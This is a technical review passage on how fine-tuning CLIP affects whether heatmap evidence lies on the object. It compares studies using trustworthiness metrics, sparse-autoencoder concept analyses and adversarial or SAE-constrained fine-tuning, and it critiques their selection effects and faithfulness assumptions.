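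Swapping the heatmaps between the two classifiers would be a useful further check. For each photograph, the test would delete pixels once in the order given by the probe's own heatmap and once in the order given by the zero-shot heatmap, and compare how fast the probe's score falls. It would then do the same for zero-shot CLIP. This avoids the problem of scale because each comparison uses a single classifier, so both curves start from the same score. If the probe's score fell no faster with its own heatmaps than with the zero-shot ones, its heatmaps would contain little information specific to the probe, and the method would be too crude to decide which classifier has the more faithful explanations.

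## How does fine-tuning change the evidence behind correct predictions?

A classifier can give the right label for the wrong reason, for instance by recognising a basketball from the gym floor. Agarwal's study compared how well heatmaps describe zero-shot CLIP and a linear probe. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead checked whether the heatmap lies on the object when the label is correct. On average, the heatmap was on the object less often after all three kinds of fine-tuning they tested. But part of this drop comes from the way they count, and the pattern is less clear for CLIP than for the two related models in the study.

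### Two measures

Wang and colleagues made heatmaps with GAME, the 2021 method that multiplies attention weights by gradients. They add up the heatmap's values over the object and divide by the total over the whole picture. If the result is at least 0.5, the evidence counts as valid. This gives two measures:

prediction trustworthiness = correct with valid evidence / all correct

inference reliability = correct with valid evidence / all with valid evidence

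Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, 60 of them with valid evidence. For another 10 images, the heatmap lies on the object but the label is wrong. Prediction trustworthiness, the share of correct predictions that have valid evidence, is 60/80 = 75%. Inference reliability, the share of predictions with valid evidence that are correct, is 60/70 = 86%. For wrong predictions, the heatmap explains the true label instead of the one the model chose.

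The study covers CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 and two image-text models from Salesforce, ALBEF and BLIP. The datasets are ImageNet, Caltech-101 (everyday objects), Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) and the CUB bird photographs. The three kinds of fine-tuning are a linear probe, which leaves the image encoder frozen, and contrastive and full fine-tuning, which update it. The averages over all 16 combinations of model and dataset are as follows:

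| | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Contrastive fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.7% | 72.5% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| Prediction trustworthiness | 71.3% | 64.8% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Inference reliability | 56.7% | 75.7% | 81.7% | 83.5% |

Inference reliability is the accuracy on images with valid evidence. It stays within about 3 points of overall accuracy in every column, so its large rise after fine-tuning mostly reflects the models' higher overall accuracy.

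Prediction trustworthiness also depends on how people marked the objects. CUB and Caltech-101 have outlines, while ImageNet and Stanford Dogs have boxes, which include some background, such as the grass around a dog. If a box fills more than half the picture, a heatmap spread evenly over the whole picture passes. This may be one reason why zero-shot scores are above 90% on Stanford Dogs and below 50% on CUB. Comparisons within a dataset are safer because the annotations are the same for every classifier.

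### Checks and exceptions

Fine-tuning lowered prediction trustworthiness in 40 of the 48 comparisons with the zero-shot model, including all 24 on ImageNet and Stanford Dogs. On ImageNet, the drops ranged from 3 to 9 points. Wang and colleagues also tested the two CLIP models on ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise and other corruptions. Fine-tuned models again had lower prediction trustworthiness and higher inference reliability at every strength of corruption. Changing the optimiser or learning rate made little difference, although all the results come from single training runs.

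They repeated one experiment, ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, with a second heatmap method that uses the gradients of the attention weights alone:

| Prediction trustworthiness | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Contrastive | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 89.4% | 84.1% | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| Gradients alone | 74.8% | 63.6% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

The order is the same, but changing the heatmap method lowers the scores by 15 to 20 points, more than any kind of fine-tuning does. The two methods also use the same gradients, so they could share errors.

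Six of the eight exceptions are on CUB. The largest is for the fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, whose score rose from 30.6% to 55.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest the exceptions arise because ALBEF and BLIP could recognise few bird species before fine-tuning, with zero-shot accuracies of 12% and 17%. That can't explain the three CLIP exceptions on CUB, because CLIP already labelled more than half of the birds correctly. ALBEF's score on CUB also fell sharply after linear probing and full fine-tuning.

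Averaging the CLIP models separately gives a different result:

| Prediction trustworthiness | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Contrastive | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models | 70.0% | 68.3% | 63.9% | 71.9% |
| ALBEF and BLIP | 72.5% | 61.3% | 72.0% | 62.1% |

For CLIP, full fine-tuning averages slightly higher than zero-shot, but only because of an exceptional result on CUB. Without CUB, the averages are 75.7% for zero-shot and 74.3% for full fine-tuning. Contrastive fine-tuning seems to harm CLIP and to do almost no harm to the other two models. With only one run per combination, it is hard to know whether repeated runs would show the same differences.

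### Different classifiers, different images

Prediction trustworthiness is the share of correct predictions that have valid evidence, so it can fall when a classifier labels more images correctly, even if the evidence for its earlier correct predictions doesn't change. Suppose zero-shot CLIP labels 60 of 100 images correctly, 54 of them with valid evidence, which is 90%. Fine-tuning doesn't change the labels or heatmaps of these 60 images, but the model now also labels 20 harder images correctly, 14 of them with valid evidence. It therefore has valid evidence for 68 of 80 correct predictions, and its prediction trustworthiness drops by 5 points to 85%.

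Comparing the classifiers only on the 60 images that both label correctly would avoid this selection effect. In the example, both would score 54 of 60 (90%). If fine-tuning had made the model rely more on the background, the fine-tuned model's score would be lower on these images too, perhaps 48 of 60. Wang and colleagues chose their example pictures this way, using only images that all four classifiers labelled correctly. For a picture of a hat, the fine-tuned models' heatmaps are stronger on the person's body or the background. This is the right kind of comparison, but a few examples don't show how often this shift happens.

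Their tables do allow a rough check. Because the heatmap always explains the true label, every test image has either valid or invalid evidence, even if the prediction is wrong. Multiplying accuracy by prediction trustworthiness gives the share of all images that are correct with valid evidence, and dividing this by inference reliability gives the share of all images with valid evidence. For zero-shot ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, the second share is 0.584 × 0.894 / 0.611 ≈ 85%. Doing this for all 16 combinations gives these averages:

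| Share of all test images | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Contrastive | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with valid evidence | 39.1% | 48.1% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| Correct with invalid evidence | 14.6% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 27.0% |
| Valid evidence, right or wrong label | 67.6% | 62.8% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Fine-tuning increases both kinds of correct prediction. The last row has no selection effect, because every classifier is evaluated on the same images. The drop from zero-shot is smaller there, at about half a point instead of 3.3 points for contrastive fine-tuning, 1.8 instead of 4.3 for full fine-tuning, and 4.8 instead of 6.5 for the linear probe.

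So selection probably accounts for much of the reported decline, but not all of it. On ImageNet, the share of images with valid evidence fell by 4 to 7 points with the linear probe for all four models. The row also includes images the classifiers got wrong, so it can't replace a comparison on images that both label correctly.

### Did the evidence move, or only the heatmap?

Wang and colleagues leave faithfulness out of their study, arguing that faithfulness tests assess heatmap methods and that earlier work had already found GAME to be the most faithful method for transformers. Their results show which image regions the heatmaps highlight. We can conclude that the model's evidence lies in those regions only if we assume that GAME describes the zero-shot and fine-tuned models equally well. This assumption is doubtful because GAME did clearly worse than Grad-ECLIP and CCI in the deletion tests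 on CLIP's ViT-B/16.

Heatmaps for text-derived and learned weights are difficult to compare because whatever CLIP's class sentences have in common affects the heatmap for one class's score, even though it cancels when the model compares labels. A zero-shot heatmap for "hat" may therefore partly show what makes the picture match any sentence of the form "a photo of a ...". If that is usually the most prominent object, zero-shot heatmaps would tend to highlight objects regardless of what decided between the labels. There is no reason to expect a linear probe to learn the same common part. Subtracting the average heatmap over all classes, as Gandelsman and colleagues do, would remove this difference.

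The comparison also depends heavily on the explanation method. Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, ran pointing tests on 12,419 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. With Grad-CAM, the heatmap's highest point was on the object for 51.0% of images for zero-shot CLIP and 33.3% for a linear probe. With plain gradients, the figures were 25.8% and 27.8%, respectively. The probe therefore appears to rely much less on the object than zero-shot CLIP does when measured with Grad-CAM, but about as much when measured with plain gradients.

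### Testing the shortcut explanation

Wang and colleagues blame shortcuts in the training data. If all the pictures of a class share a watermark or a background, the model can lower its loss by associating that feature with the label. Training doesn't correct this because the loss rewards correct labels regardless of the evidence behind them.

This is plausible, and *StarFT* also found that fine-tuned models struggle to avoid spurious correlations. But the heatmaps are at most indirect evidence of shortcuts, because the study that produced them didn't measure shortcuts. One test would be to take images that both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models label correctly, put each object on a new background, and compare how much accuracy each model loses. The fine-tuned model should lose more if fine-tuning taught it to use backgrounds.

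A second test would change the training data. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of CLIP on ordinary photographs and another on the same objects with randomly swapped backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the class. If shortcuts are the cause, the drop in valid evidence should mostly disappear in the second copy. Researchers could also add a watermark to one class during training, then move it to pictures of other classes for testing. If the predicted labels changed, that would show that the model had learned the watermark, and researchers could then check whether the heatmaps highlighted it.

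### Existing concepts, new classes

A model can learn a shortcut without learning new visual concepts. In Wang and colleagues' supplement, average prediction trustworthiness fell most with two methods that leave the image encoder frozen. CoOp is a form of prompt learning, and Tip-Adapter adds a trainable store of features from labelled images. The average was 70.0% for zero-shot CLIP, 54.4% for CoOp and 52.2% for Tip-Adapter. The image embeddings were the same in all three cases, so only the way the classifier used them can have changed.

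Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, studied this kind of change directly. Their PatchSAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on the vectors of the image token and all the patches in the second-to-last layer of CLIP's ViT-B/16. It has 49,152 units and shows where in the picture each one is active. They compared CLIP with MaPLe, which keeps CLIP's weights frozen and adds a few learned vectors to the inputs of both encoders and their early layers.

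For each class, they found the units that were active on the most patches before and after training, then counted how many appeared or disappeared:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Highly active before and after | Newly active | No longer active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 56.3% → 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | 69.9% → 73.8% | 11.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1% → 75.2% | 8.85 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
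| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% → 73.1% | 6.90 | 4.10 | 0.50 |

On Flowers102, accuracy rose by 32 points while the most active units barely changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that MaPLe mainly connects the right classes to concepts CLIP already recognised. The main exception is EuroSAT, whose pictures are the least like ordinary photographs.

A masking experiment supports this. The researchers kept only the units most typical of an image's class, rebuilt the layer's output from them and ran the rest of the model. With the same number of units, MaPLe was right more often than CLIP. Choosing units by class reveals some information about the answer, but it does so for both models, so the comparison is still useful.

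However, the method may miss some new concepts. Lim and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the original CLIP, so it has no unit for a direction that appears only after adaptation. This is less worrying because they also trained an autoencoder on a version of MaPLe and found similar results in the masking test. They did not test full fine-tuning.

The reassignment can also lower accuracy on classes left out of training. MaPLe trained on half of each dataset's classes, and on the other half its accuracy was sometimes lower than CLIP's. For car models, it was 60.6%, compared with 66.5% for CLIP.

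If the same happens in a linear probe, a background concept such as "meadow" could already be in CLIP's embedding, and training could give it more weight for the class "cow". PatchSAE could help test this, since it shows whether a unit is active on the object or around it. For images that both classifiers label correctly, we could turn off the background units and compare how much the margin between the top two labels falls in each classifier.

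### Fine-tuning for clearer heatmaps

Some kinds of fine-tuning appear to improve explanations. Gong and colleagues trained CLIP's image encoder for two passes over ImageNet's pictures, without labels or captions. For each picture x, their method looks for a small change δ to the pixels that moves the embedding as far as possible from the original CLIP's embedding v₀. It then updates the encoder to undo this movement:

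min over the encoder, max over δ: ½ ‖f(x + z + δ) − v₀‖² − h(δ)

Here f is the encoder being trained, z is a little random noise, and h penalises large changes and prevents any pixel from changing by more than ε. Gong and colleagues show that this approximately penalises the gradients of the image-text similarity with respect to the pixels. The penalty is close to a sum of absolute values, the kind of penalty that gives SpLiCE its short word lists, so it pushes most of the gradients towards zero.

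They tested the new encoder on the 12,419 photographs with outlined objects, using zero-shot classification. The last column gives the average of the ratio for which Wang and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5.

| Heatmap method | Highest point on the object | Share of heatmap on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 25.8% → 71.2% | 31.3% → 54.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 51.0% → 74.0% | 43.7% → 63.8% |
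| Grad-ECLIP | 86.6% → 87.4% | 60.5% → 62.8% |

The gain is very large for plain gradients, which the training is designed to make sparse, and small for Grad-ECLIP. If Grad-ECLIP's maps are faithful, the original CLIP already relied mostly on the object, but the simple methods did not show it. In that case, the training made CLIP easier to explain without changing its evidence much. For a linear probe on the new encoder, the pointing score with Grad-CAM rose only from 33.3% to 33.6%.

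Gong and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked pixels from whole datasets and trained new networks on what was left. Accuracy fell faster when the new encoder's heatmaps were used to rank the pixels. Retraining avoids testing a model on pictures with missing parts when it has never seen any, but the result depends on how much information about the class the remaining pixels contain. A heatmap that outlined every object perfectly would do well even if CLIP had used the background, so the test doesn't measure faithfulness to CLIP.

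In one study, 20 people saw pictures, each with four unlabelled Grad-CAM heatmaps, one for each candidate class, and guessed which heatmap belonged to the correct class. When the model had been wrong, they guessed correctly 40% of the time with the original CLIP and 65% with the fine-tuned model. When it had been right, there was almost no difference (73% and 74%). Each percentage comes from only five pictures. Participants also often chose the sparsest heatmap, which would favour the fine-tuned model if its sparsest heatmap tends to be the one for the true class.

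The fine-tuning that made the heatmaps clearer also lowered zero-shot accuracy. With a ViT-L/14 model, average accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 73.0% to 61.0% at ε = 4/255, the strength used for the heatmap results above. At ε = 1/255 the average fell only to 70.1%, but accuracy on EuroSAT fell by about half, from 62.7% to 31.6%.

These results don't contradict Wang and colleagues' findings, because this training uses no class labels and keeps the embeddings near the original ones. The model therefore has little opportunity to learn to associate a background with a class.

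### Fine-tuning with a fixed dictionary

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, do use labels, but try to make the model work with the concepts it already has. They train a sparse autoencoder on zero-shot CLIP's image embeddings and freeze it. Full fine-tuning then uses the loss

cross-entropy + λ₁ ‖Δv − D Δa‖² + λ₂ · (average activation of units that were off before)

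where Δv is the change in the image embedding, Δa the change in the units' activations and D the dictionary. The second term penalises changes that the dictionary can't express. The third penalises units that were inactive for the same image in zero-shot CLIP. To stop confusing a fire truck with a pickup truck, the model can therefore strengthen "ladder" and weaken "red paint" freely if both were already active, while activating a new unit is costly.

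The table compares this method, SAE-FT, with ordinary full fine-tuning, weight ensembling and a penalty on ‖Δv‖², all with a ViT-B/16 model. The shifted test sets contain sketches, unusual renderings and other difficult images of ImageNet's classes.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Average on four shifted sets | Active units shared with zero-shot | Variation the old dictionary misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
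| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% | 22% |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% | 128% |
| Weight ensembling | 81.7% | 64.4% | 43% | 65% |
| Simple penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% | 23% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% | 25% |

After ordinary full fine-tuning, the old dictionary reconstructs image embeddings less accurately than if every image were assigned the average embedding, which would give an error of 100%. A concept explanation built for zero-shot CLIP is therefore useless for the fine-tuned model. Morelli and colleagues say that this fine-tuning erases about 80% of the concepts. That claim is too strong, because a concept such as "ladder" may have moved to a new direction, where a dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model could find it.

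SAE-FT and the simple penalty both keep the old dictionary usable, with nearly the same accuracy. Morelli and colleagues call SAE-FT's gain in accuracy marginal and see greater control over the concepts as its main advantage. Its higher share of common units is consistent with greater control, although the loss directly rewards that share.

They also report that the active units point more towards the correct class's embedding, with an average cosine of 0.086, compared with 0.071 for the simple penalty and 0.058 for zero-shot CLIP. Training a model to score the correct class higher would tend to cause this alignment whatever the units meant.

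Morelli and colleagues' best example is an image of a pirate ship that zero-shot CLIP labels "schooner". Before fine-tuning, a schooner unit is the most active and a pirate ship unit comes second. After fine-tuning, the order is reversed and the label is correct. Both units were active before and after, as in Lim and colleagues' results. The activations and the label changed together, but Morelli and colleagues include no heatmap or faithfulness test, so the example doesn't show that one change caused the other. They could test this by lowering the pirate ship unit's activation again in the fine-tuned model and seeing whether the label returns to "schooner".
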